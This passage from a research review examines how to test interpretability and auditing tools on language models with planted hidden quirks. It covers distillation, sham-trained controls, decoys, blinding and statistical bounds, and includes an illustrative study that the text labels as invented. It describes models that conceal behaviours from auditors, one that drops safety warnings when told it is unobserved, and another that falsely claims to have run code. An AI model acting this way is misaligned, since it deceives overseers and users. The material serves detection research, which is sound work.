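When the team used a language model to write new training pairs for the submarine quirk, instead of adapting an existing dataset, the quirk became harder to read and the ranking of the methods changed. Switching from OLMo to Gemma also changed the ranking in some cases. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the large gaps weren't due to chance in a single training run. However, the team tested this only on the cake quirk, which was hard to read in general.

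Unlike in Minder and colleagues' experiments, mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably hide the quirk. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. One reason may be that Szablewski and colleagues trained until the behaviour was equally strong with and without mixing, whereas Minder and colleagues kept the number of planted documents fixed, so mixing could weaken the behaviour. Reaching equal strength sometimes took more examples of the behaviour. The submarine demonstrations in OLMo, for instance, needed about 1,500 with mixing and 1,040 without. The extra examples may have restored the trace along with the behaviour.

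All the scores in the table also depend on having the original model for comparison. When the team applied the logit lens to the most readable organism alone, its score at the same layer fell from 0.687 to 0.00001. An auditor of a new commercial model may not have a similar earlier version without the behaviour.

### Copying a behaviour from another model

Szablewski and colleagues made another 96 models by distillation. A "teacher" model with the quirk answered a set of prompts, and the team trained a clean "student" model on those answers. They always built the two on different base models, because a model can pass preferences to a copy of itself through data that seems unrelated, which is how the cat-loving model picked up its preference from numbers.

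The quirks were about as strong in the students as in the teachers but much harder to identify. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% for organisms trained directly. The rate was lowest for students of integrated DPO teachers, at 4.8%. For students of ordinary DPO teachers it was 6.0%, lower than even the 10.8% for the integrated DPO organisms themselves.

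The team suggests that fine-tuning data is often written in an unnatural style that shows up in the activations, whereas a student trains only on answers in its teacher's usual style, with the quirk included. Style can't be the full explanation, because some students were fairly easy to read even though their teachers had no extra training and showed the quirk only because they were instructed to. That comparison is imperfect, though, because these teachers and some of their students also showed the quirk where it didn't belong.

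Szablewski and colleagues recommend distilled models because they make difficult tests and because distillation takes far less compute than repeating a stage of a model's original training. But a harder test isn't necessarily more realistic. Nobody knows whether a natural quirk would be as hard to read as a distilled model's, as easy as a directly trained model's, or somewhere in between.

### What else the training changed

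Two model organisms can show a quirk equally often and still differ in other ways. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two of Szablewski and colleagues' cake models with matching quirks. One answered an ordinary chat question normally, but the other got stuck repeating itself. No company would release the second model, so a tool's result on it may not apply to released models.

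They propose that researchers check three things:

- **Behaviour:** the model shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
- **Capability:** the model does about as well as the original on tests of general knowledge and chat quality.
- **Naturalness:** neither the model's written reasoning nor its activations give it away.

To score the reasoning, they give a language-model judge solutions to maths problems from the organism and the original model, then ask it which of the two wrote a new solution. The score is 2 × (1 − accuracy), with a maximum of 1. The organism scores 1 if the judge is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, and 0.5 if the judge is right 75% of the time. To score the activations, they use Minder and colleagues' method and subtract the share of relevant words from 1.

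Researchers who used the activation score to select organisms would keep the ones on which Minder and colleagues' method fails, so those organisms couldn't fairly test that method or others like it. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that researchers could tune organisms to these scores without making them more realistic.

They first applied the checks to 80 of the models from *Pando*. These models reached 86% of the original model's chat quality and scored only 0.47 for natural reasoning. When they planted the same decision rules with DPO instead, chat quality rose to about 94% and the natural reasoning score to about 0.88.

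They then repeated *Pando*'s comparison of tools on both sets of models. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had improved most. Together, the capability and naturalness scores explained 25% of the variation in that improvement. Circuit tracing showed a weaker relation that depended on a few of the models, and the other tools showed no reliable relation. Damage to an organism can therefore affect a comparison between tools, though it apparently doesn't affect all tools equally.

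### Moving an organism back towards the original

Wang and colleagues also suggest a way to repair some of the damage, called model merging. It takes a weighted average of the original weights, *W*₀, and the weights after training, *W*₁:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁

Setting *q* to 1 leaves the organism unchanged, and setting it to 0 restores the original model. For example, if training raised a weight from 2.0 to 3.0, a *q* of 0.8 gives 2.8. The hope is that some value of *q* keeps the behaviour and undoes much of the damage.

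They tried this on a new set of models that answer medical questions with a planted bias. The models favoured rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. One model with the age bias chose the biased answer 72% of the time. Reducing *q* to 0.8 didn't weaken the bias, but at 0.6 the rate fell below the team's minimum of 60%. As *q* fell, the model's accuracy on ordinary medical questions rose from 82% of the original model's towards 97%.

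Merging helped modestly overall. It raised the average of the capability and naturalness scores from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias, and by 0.005 or less for the other two biases. Most of the improvement came from DPO, which preserved medical accuracy much better than training directly on the biased answers did. Only 58 of the 315 merged models met the team's standard for showing the bias at the right times, compared with 34 of the 72 unmerged DPO models, partly because the team tried values of *q* as low as 0.5.

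The advice on mixing unrelated data into the training set conflicts. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much as possible, as long as the model still learns the behaviour. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data by default, because it made the written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. For example, some models started to use the bulleted lists that were common in the chat data. But Wang and colleagues' medical organisms had almost no readable traces even without mixing, so mixing had little to remove. It may still be worthwhile for an organism whose activations clearly reveal its training.

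### Two meanings of "realistic"

The two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether realism makes a quirk harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues found that their most realistic training method often did. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the same OLMo organisms and found that the logit lens worked better on those closer to the original model. The rank correlations were +0.76 for general knowledge, +0.61 for chat quality and +0.58 for natural reasoning.

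Part of the answer is that "realistic" has two meanings. Szablewski and colleagues use it for a model that picked up its quirk as a small part of its normal training, while Wang and colleagues use it for a finished model that is as capable as the original and writes as naturally. A model given a quirk after normal training, for example with careful DPO, can meet the second standard without meeting the first.

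The studies also made different comparisons. Szablewski and colleagues compared training methods for one quirk at a time, and their result for integrated DPO comes mainly from activation oracles and steering. Wang and colleagues calculated correlations for the logit lens across 19 organisms with three different quirks. In Szablewski and colleagues' measurements, all five submarine models had higher logit lens scores than any of the other 14. If the submarine models were also the least damaged, the correlation could be positive even if damage had no effect on readability.

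Wang and colleagues found that DPO generally preserved the organisms' capabilities better than training on demonstrations or documents did, but the submarine quirk was easiest to read in a model trained on demonstrations. The submarine results therefore don't suggest that less damage makes a quirk easier to read.

Their medical organisms are a better test because they include many models for each bias, 163 models in total. The table shows the correlation between an organism's capability and the share of words from the Jacobian lens that related to its bias.

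| | Race bias | Gender bias | Age bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | +0.32 | +0.11 | −0.27 |
| Chat quality | +0.29 | −0.40 | −0.49 |
| Accuracy on medical questions | +0.49 | +0.01 | −0.33 |

More capable organisms were easier to read when they had the race bias but harder when they had the age bias, so being closer to the original doesn't in general make a behaviour easier to read.

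Both findings can be true. Severe damage could hide a quirk by making a model's internal predictions less coherent, so repairing the damage would make the quirk easier to read. Spreading the quirk through a large and varied training set could also hide it, by weakening the constant trace that narrow training leaves. This explanation fits the results but is untested, and Wang and colleagues stress that their evidence is only correlational.

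The behaviour itself also matters. When the medical organisms gave a biased answer, their written reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time, gender 44% and age 9%. An auditing agent that could only talk to the models found the race bias easiest to identify and the age bias hardest. All three had the same base model, so it can't explain the difference.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

The study by Karvonen and colleagues comes closest to a comparison with fresh serum, because it tested behaviours that nobody had planted. The researchers therefore needed another way to find out what caused those behaviours. In their study, three interpretability tools failed to help agents predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model.

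They collected 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had a language model pick out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edited the prompt and collected new responses. In one case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. When the agent changed "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy.

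A proposed cause counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by 15 points or less. The agent had thought the false causes worth testing, so they were hard to dismiss as implausible.

The predicting agents did pay attention to the tools. Some of the output helped them, but cases where it misled them or left out what they needed offset this benefit. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night searching for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

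They think planted behaviours are easier because they put something out of place in the activations. If a model is hiding a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the conversation. But the cause of a natural behaviour is often already visible in the prompt. The tools usually showed both the cause and the behaviour, but not that one led to the other. A tool that describes activations in words described the connection for only 0.6% of the true causes.

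This is a good reason to doubt that success on model organisms will carry over to natural behaviours. But it isn't a clean test of commutability, because the agents' task also differed from an auditor's. To separate the effect of planting from that of the task, researchers would have to ask the same question about planted and natural behaviours.

The study also leaves out tools that alter activations, such as steering, because using one would come close to running the experiment the agents were supposed to predict. Nobody knows how many of the outcomes an agent could predict without running the experiment, so even a perfect reading of the activations might not have helped much.

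Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases where the tool that describes activations in words had suggested why a model behaved oddly. Claude Opus could guess all four causes from a description of the behaviour alone. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language. An auditor wouldn't have needed the tool in these cases, which counts against the common defence that these tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Four cases are too few, though, to show that the tool never suggests anything new.

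## Which practices carry over to interpretability, and what would they require?

Most of the ways other fields test their methods have some counterpart for neural networks. Interpretability researchers have already tried several, though rarely together, and some called for stricter tests before most of today's tools existed.

### Three arguments for stricter tests

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue against trusting explanations just because they look right. One of their examples is saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a network's decision. Earlier researchers had found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after all the network's weights were replaced with random ones. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in an image without using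 any information about the network. People also notice outlines, so the maps looked sensible whether or not they described the network.

Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to make claims that an experiment could refute. Nobody can refute the claim that neurons which respond to particular features are "the foundation" of a network, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. A stronger claim is that switching off neurons that respond to curves will make the network worse at recognising round objects, and that switching off the most selective ones will do the most damage. Researchers should also say what result would favour a rival explanation, such as the network storing curves in combinations of neurons.

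Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, suggests that neuroscientists try their analysis methods on artificial networks, where they can record every unit and change any connection. Each trial would get one of four grades:

1. The method gives no interpretable result.
2. The result is interpretable but doesn't suggest an experiment.
3. The result suggests an experiment.
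4. The experiment confirms the result.

Researchers would choose the methods and networks in advance and report every outcome, including the failures.

Lindsay also argues against planted answers, because researchers who know the right answer may steer a method towards it without noticing, and answers simple enough to plant may favour methods that find only simple answers. Lindsay therefore prefers to test methods on trained networks that nobody understands yet. Hiding the answer from whoever runs the method deals with the steering, but the possible bias towards simple answers is harder to remove. However, in a network nobody understands, researchers can use a follow-up experiment to confirm what a method found, but they can't count what it missed, and planted answers are useful mainly because they make that count possible.

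*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to *B* copies with random weights, then calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

The paper tries this on BERT with 20 random copies. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of any layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer of the trained network did significantly better than the random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

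Twenty copies is a small number for this test. The lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a single random copy that does as well as the trained network makes the result non-significant. A strict correction for testing all 12 layers would require at least 239 copies. The paper calls ruling out such artefacts "a very low bar", since a trained network can differ from a random one in many ways unrelated to the claim.

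### What the practices mean for a network

| Practice | In a test on a neural network | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dose series | Plant the same behaviour at several measured strengths | Another trained model for each strength |
| Matched negatives | Give other models the same training without the behaviour | Another trained model for each control |
| Hidden decoys | Offer false candidates along with the true one | Checking that the false ones really are false |
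| Step-by-step testing | Give each stage of the analysis the correct output of the stage before | A known answer for every stage |
| Blinding | Hide the answer from whoever runs the tool and interprets its output | Separate people or models for planting, auditing and scoring |
| Unseen test sets | Keep some planted answers from the people who build tools | New answers whenever the old ones leak |
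| Shared reference materials | Let everyone test on the same models | Checking the models and keeping records of them |

### Dose series

The best-known collections of model organisms don't include a proper dose series. Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of each quirk across training methods but didn't vary it. Their stronger quirks seemed easier to detect, but the quirks also differed in other ways, so strength may not be the reason. To find out, the researchers suggest training each quirk at several matched strengths. Merging the trained model with the original model could be another way to set the strength, but it would also undo other effects of the training.

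A dose series takes much less compute when researchers plant a change in a model's activations, because this needs no training. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) did this with eight open models and asked each one whether anything in its computation had changed. Across 11,216 pairs of trials at various strengths, the AUC was about 0.5007, where guessing scores 0.5. Besides finding no significant difference, the paper used an equivalence test, which shows how large an effect could still be, and found that any advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points.

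### Sham-trained models

A sham-trained model goes through the same training as a model organism, but without the planted behaviour. It is a better negative control than the original model, which Sheshadri and colleagues compared their AuditBench models with. If a tool reports something odd about an organism but not about the original, it may have detected either the planted behaviour or just the fine-tuning.

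In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made five organisms, each with a hidden behaviour and a matching control. One organism stops warning users about obvious dangers when its instructions say that nobody will review its answers. Its control had similar training but always gives the warning. The team tried ten ways of eliciting the hidden behaviours, collecting 100 answers per model for each, and couldn't tell the organisms from the controls.

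They then trained a random share of each model's adjustable weights on open examples of the behaviour. When they trained 5% of the weights, the organism picked up the behaviour more strongly than its control in all five pairs. When they trained too few, neither model learned it, and when they trained too many, the difference shrank. A tool's settings can therefore hide a difference, just as the strength of a planted signal can.

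Some of their other comparisons had weaker controls. They compared seven AuditBench models with the original Qwen3-14B, so part of the difference could come from fine-tuning in general. They also studied Qwen3.6-35B, a released model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the adjustable weights produced this behaviour at 64% of the level reached by training all of them. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. Comparing behaviours within one model rules out differences between models as an explanation, but angry outbursts may be harder to teach.

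Sometimes a single model can hold both the planted items and their controls. *CleanScore* (2026) tests ways of detecting whether a model saw benchmark questions during training. The experimenters trained models on 100 randomly chosen questions and held back another 100. They needed the second group because fine-tuning often lowers scores overall. For example, if scores fell by 2 points on the trained questions and by 6 on the others, seeing the questions added 4 points. This method doesn't work as well for a behaviour such as flattery, which could affect all of a model's answers.

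Besides the runs where nothing changed, Ferrara used a stricter control, in which a random change to the activations disrupts the model's output about as much as the planted change does. A model that detects only general disruption would react to both changes. This control is hard to get right, and Ferrara fully achieved it for only one of the eight models.

Tests also need enough clean models to measure low false alarm rates. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports how many harmful fine-tunes an agent caught at fixed false alarm rates. With one set of tools, the agent caught 59.5% at a false alarm rate of 5% but only 4.2% at 1%. When it could also run Python code, it caught 60.1% and 56.2%. The two sets of tools differ substantially only at the 1% rate, and with fewer than 100 clean models, a single false alarm puts the measured rate above that.

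### Decoys for an auditor

Enkhbayar points out that testing 512 features one by one without a correction will produce many false findings. At the usual 5% threshold, about 26 would pass by chance if none mattered. Knockoffs address this for a fixed list of features, but an auditor who writes answers in plain sentences has no such list, so the experimenters have to supply one.

In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, an agent ran 5 to 15 experiments on each odd behaviour, which yielded up to two true claims about the behaviour's causes and up to two plausible false ones. This cost about $1–2 per behaviour with Claude Opus, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model.

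In an auditing game, the behaviours planted in the other models would make good decoys. They are already written, and they are as plausible as the true answer because each is true of some model in the set. The experimenters would still have to check that the audited model doesn't happen to show them. They could then estimate the auditor's error rate much as in an entrapment test. The auditor should give an open answer before seeing the list of candidate behaviours, since recognising a behaviour is easier than thinking of it.

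### Testing one step at a time

Ferrara's models failed to report changes to their activations, so Ferrara checked whether the activations held a usable trace of the change and whether the questions were bad. A simple classifier detected the change from the activations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A model trained to report such changes got all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs right. The failure therefore arose in how the models got from their activations to their answers.

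Circuit analysis also has separate steps, and Khan and colleagues tested one of them by giving their agents the correct circuit. This works only if the mechanism was planted, not just the behaviour.

### Answers that the tester already knows

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave six published circuits to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, and its explanations often matched those of human experts. But when they asked Claude about the GPT-2 circuit for working out who receives something, it listed specific attention heads and their functions without being given any experimental results. GPT-5, which graded the explanations, had also memorized this circuit.

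The agent's ordinary output gave little sign of this. It never mentioned recognising the task, it mostly used different terms from the original paper, and it still made mistakes. To test whether it used the evidence, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. So the agent relied on its experiments to some extent, but its good performance at lower noise levels could come from memory or from a pattern still visible through the noise.

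Blinding works only if the answer is new to everyone involved, including the language models. For activation oracles and steering, Szablewski and colleagues had one language model guess the quirk from the tool's output and another, which knew the quirk, grade the guess. For the logit lens, the judge knew what to look for, so the scores measure how much evidence was present, not whether an auditor would have recognised it. A stricter test would also hide whether there is anything to find, as LIGO did with its envelope.

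Tool builders can tune a tool to a test without seeing the final scores. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models, covering six of their 14 behaviours, for developing their tools, but also included these models in the overall results. One of the 12 was the model biased against AI regulation, and the agent found that bias much more often with SAE features. Tuning may explain part of that improvement. The eight behaviours not used in development would give a cleaner comparison, which readers can make themselves because the paper reports results for every model.

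### Shared models need checking

Researchers can already download AuditBench and the models of Szablewski and colleagues. Reusing them saves a lot of training and lets different teams compare results, but the models need checking before each new use. Kane and colleagues decided in advance how clearly an AuditBench model had to differ from the original Qwen model in its planted behaviour, and tested their method on seven models that met this standard. Szablewski and colleagues found after their experiments that one of the datasets they had mixed into training contained many duplicates. Mistakes can remain in a reference material after people start using it, as with the ERCC controls that turned out to be the wrong strand.

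A useful certificate for a shared model would state how often the model shows the planted behaviour, how often it does so when it shouldn't, how capable it otherwise is and how its makers trained it. Published answers can end up in the training data of later models, so an independent group would have to keep some of the models secret and replace them over time.

### How many planted cases are enough

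A tool that finds every planted behaviour may still miss many others. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Planted cases, none missed | Upper bound on the true miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 56 | 5.2% |
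| 92 | 3.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A single miss in ten cases would raise the bound from 26% to 39%. The same formula applies to false alarms, with clean models in place of planted cases.

Variants of one behaviour don't count as independent cases. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, each planted in four models. If a tool found all 56, treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 5.2% on its miss rate. But a tool that can't detect a subtle preference for Russia's interests in one model will probably struggle with the other three models that have it. If the four versions always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 14 independent cases and the bound would be 19%. The real figure is somewhere in between. Running an agent 16 times on the same model doesn't add independent cases either, although it does show how reliably the agent finds that behaviour.

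The formula also assumes that the planted behaviours are a random sample of the ones that matter. Nobody has a list of those to sample from, so the bound applies only to behaviours similar to the planted ones.

### An illustrative study

The study below is invented, including its results, to show how these practices could work together. The experimenters plant 40 quite different behaviours, each at five strengths and by two training methods (example conversations and invented documents), which makes 400 models. They also train 40 sham models, one for each behaviour, with 20 by each method.

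To set the strength of the behaviour, the experimenters keep the training set the same size and change the share of examples that contain the behaviour. For a sham model, the share is zero. For the other models, they adjust the share until the model shows the behaviour 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the time on new prompts.

An AI agent audits each of the 440 models twice, once with chat alone and once with the tool, with no memory of earlier audits. That makes 880 audits, about as many as Sheshadri and colleagues ran for each set of tools. Training the models would cost more than auditing them. The agent is told that a model may have nothing planted in it. It gives one answer, or reports that it found nothing, and only then sees ten candidates. For an organism, one candidate is true and nine come from other models. For a sham model, all ten are false, and one of them is the behaviour that its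 training would otherwise have planted.

The tool's developers practise on AuditBench and never see the new models. The experimenters publish their analysis plan before the audits start.

| How often the model shows the behaviour | Conversations, chat alone | Conversations, with tool | Documents, chat alone | Documents, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
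| 10% | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| 20% | 8 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| 40% | 19 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| 80% | 33 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sham models (false reports) | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

On the models trained on documents, the tool finds 18 more behaviours than chat alone at a strength of 20%, but only five more at 80%, where chat already finds most of them. A test that used only strong behaviours would therefore have underrated the tool. The tool hardly helps with the models trained on conversations, so a test that used only models trained on documents would have overrated it. Finding 40 out of 40 strong behaviours planted with documents gives an upper bound of 7.2% on the miss rate, but only for behaviours of that kind.

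Along with these gains, the tool produces more false reports, which would have gone unnoticed without the sham models. False reports rise from 4 of 40 without the tool to 11 of 40 (28%) with it, and the true rate with the tool could be anywhere from about 15% to 44%.

The candidate lists help explain the poor result on conversations. At a strength of 20%, the agent found 10 of the 40 behaviours with the tool. Suppose that, when given the lists, it accepts the true candidate for 28 of the 40 models and accepts 15% of the false candidates. Accepting candidates at random at that 15% rate would pick out only 6 true ones, so the agent would have had useful evidence but often failed to think of the right explanation. However, it would accept an average of 0.7 true candidates and 1.35 false ones per list, so only about a third of the candidates it accepted would be right.

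The experimenters would publish the whole table and the results for each behaviour, and count 40 independent cases instead of 400. For the models trained on conversations, they would follow Ferrara and report how large a benefit the data rule out, not only that the tool made no significant difference.

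## Where does the comparison with other sciences break down?

Genomics and neuroscience rely on facts about molecules and neurons that may not hold for neural networks. For example, a laboratory can add a known RNA to a sample without changing the RNA already there, and each added molecule has one correct sequence. Networks differ on both points and on several others. Some of these differences matter less than they seem to, and a few make networks easier to test.

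### Planting can change the rest of the network

ERCC controls mix with a cell's own RNA but don't alter it. Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model, and the model uses many of the same weights for everything it does. Training a model to mention submarines might therefore change how it handles military history, or even arithmetic. Experimenters who test a tool on that model are testing it against a background they have changed.

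The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Spike-ins use up some of the sequencer's reads, and in the Golden Spike experiment the extra labelled RNA made the empty probe sets 50% brighter. Fine-tuning doesn't always rebuild a network. Sheng and Fu cite research in which the circuits a model used to track entities persisted across stages of training.

Experimenters can also measure how much the training disturbed the model, because they usually have an exact copy from before it. By comparing models in this way, researchers discovered that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces. The objection is a good reason to check each planted model against its original and a sham-trained control, but it doesn't rule out planting.

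### One network can have many correct explanations

If two programs report different sequences for one RNA molecule, at least one of them is wrong. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and a given set of assumptions determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

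Researchers trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An even smaller, hypothetical network shows how more than one explanation can fit. Its first unit adds the inputs, its second unit subtracts that sum from 2, and its output is the smaller of the two results.

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
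| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If an analyst counts any value above 0 as "yes", unit 1 means "at least one input is on", unit 2 means "at least one is off", and the output requires both units to be "yes". If the analyst counts only 2 as "yes", unit 1 means "both are on", unit 2 means "both are off", and the output requires both units to be "no". Both readings give the right answer for every input, but they assign each unit a different function.

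Swapping activations can distinguish these two readings. When both inputs are 1, the experimenter can set unit 1 to 1, its value when only one input is on. The second reading predicts an output of 1, because neither unit now means "yes". The actual output is the smaller of 1 and 0, which is 0, as the first reading predicts.

Swaps didn't single out one algorithm in the network that Méloux and colleagues studied. The network had two hidden layers of three units, small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings each in terms of logic gates such as AND and OR, or about 45,500 in total. They then took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps under every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for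 each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of units per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These are undercounts because the team tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

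Proteomics has ambiguous cases too, such as a peptide that two proteins share, but another measurement might show which protein is present. Méloux and colleagues had no further measurement to make, because they already had every weight and activation.

It is hard to know what their counts mean for a language model. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so a language model might have fewer because it learns thousands of tasks. But it also has far more parts that could form circuits, which could raise the count. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

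### Many circuits, perhaps one mechanism

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 for working out which person receives something. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name over the wrong one every time. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

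This doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses two separate mechanisms. Choosing about 1,200 of 32,500 connections to maximise a score is a kind of training, so the search could have assembled routes that the full model doesn't use. The circuits also don't behave like independent backups. Removing the first circuit from the model reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance level, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained.

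Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give the best reply to the worry about multiple circuits. They studied a copying task in five Pythia language models, where a model that sees A B C D and later A B C has to predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each combination of model and token set, which produced 75 circuits.

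The 75 circuits seem to describe one computation, although they looked specialised and those for rare tokens were larger. Connections that ACDC had selected for only one band also helped with the others, and swapping activations between bands worked too. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests could have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, or specialisation inside a single component.

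The two studies are compatible because Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for circuits with little overlap, while Makou and colleagues ran an ordinary search and looked for what its results had in common. Testers could follow the second approach by repeating a search and scoring the connections that most runs select.

Describing a network more coarsely can also make the answer more stable but less specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were very consistent, but removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to a task but much less consistent.

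Méloux and colleagues also consider whether it matters if explanations are unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics and get the same predictions. An explanation that lets people predict and control a network may likewise be good enough. This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree in the situations that matter. The two readings of the invented network agreed on all four inputs but disagreed when someone changed a unit.

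Chen and colleagues object that tests such as INTERPBENCH assume a single right answer. A partial defence is that INTERPBENCH's networks were trained so that swaps in components outside the planted circuit wouldn't affect the output. This training makes the answer much closer to unique, at least for whole components, but it also makes the test less realistic if natural networks spread computation across many interchangeable routes.

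### When every part is known

Even complete knowledge of a system doesn't settle what counts as understanding it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the type of chip that ran early Atari video games. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. Engineers had already mapped how all 3,510 of the chip's transistors connect.

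First they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still draw a game's opening frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors made all three games fail, while disabling any one of another 186 made only one game fail. The transistors perform simple functions, such as forming part of an adder, and none is specialised for a game, but a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

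Other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although the ones the researchers examined had no direct role in setting it. A method that reduced all the activity to six patterns picked up the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but Jonas and Kording thought this revealed little about how the chip processes information.

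Many of the findings were true. Disabling certain transistors does stop Donkey Kong while leaving the other games running. This correctly identifies transistors the game needs, but does not explain well what each transistor does. Someone who writes an answer key therefore has to choose which question it should answer, as well as know the system.

Jonas and Kording wanted the kind of account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends data to registers and an arithmetic unit, which consist of logic gates made from transistors. They also mentioned other standards for understanding a system, such as being able to repair it when it breaks or replace one part with an artificial substitute.

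The methods had some handicaps. The chip was only starting up each game, and the researchers couldn't make it repeat a single operation. They say that doing so would have made the results of disabling transistors more meaningful. They also judged the results themselves, without a numerical score. The study is good evidence that these methods can produce plausible results and still miss the textbook account, but it doesn't measure how much of that account they missed.

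### A true report can get a low score

Training a behaviour into a model leaves the mechanism unknown, so a tool can be marked wrong for a true report, as in the earlier example of a network that judged loans by postcode instead of income. In a 2025 exchange about this difficulty on the forum LessWrong, Furman (*Zach Furman's Shortform*) argued that researchers who build more capable models can rely on public benchmarks to eliminate bad ideas, but that interpretability researchers have no equivalent and so must look harder for ways they could be fooling themselves. Furman used the microprocessor study as an example.

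A researcher who worked on INTERPBENCH asked in reply why the field shouldn't require tests on models with known answers, arguing that researchers would then only have to make the models realistic enough, instead of addressing every possible source of doubt. Furman agreed that this was a good direction but saw a dilemma. Researchers who train a model realistically don't know whether it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, they have to worry about whether the training or the algorithm is realistic. Furman didn't think the problem was unsolvable, but concluded that nobody should just chase a higher score on INTERPBENCH.

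A partial solution is to train a model without dictating its mechanism, then check the mechanism before testing the tool. Makou and colleagues did this to find out whether their own methods could detect two different computations. They trained small transformers on a task with two cues, one meaning "copy a token from the prompt" and the other meaning "ignore the prompt and answer from memory".

By removing components directly, they confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six of the trained models. Their usual analysis then detected this difference in the same models.

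This check provides less information than a full answer key, because it shows that two mechanisms differ but not how each one works. It also removes components, much as ACDC does, so the check and the tool could miss the same things. If researchers keep only the models where the check gives a clear result, they may leave out the hardest cases.

### Nothing takes the place of a paired recording

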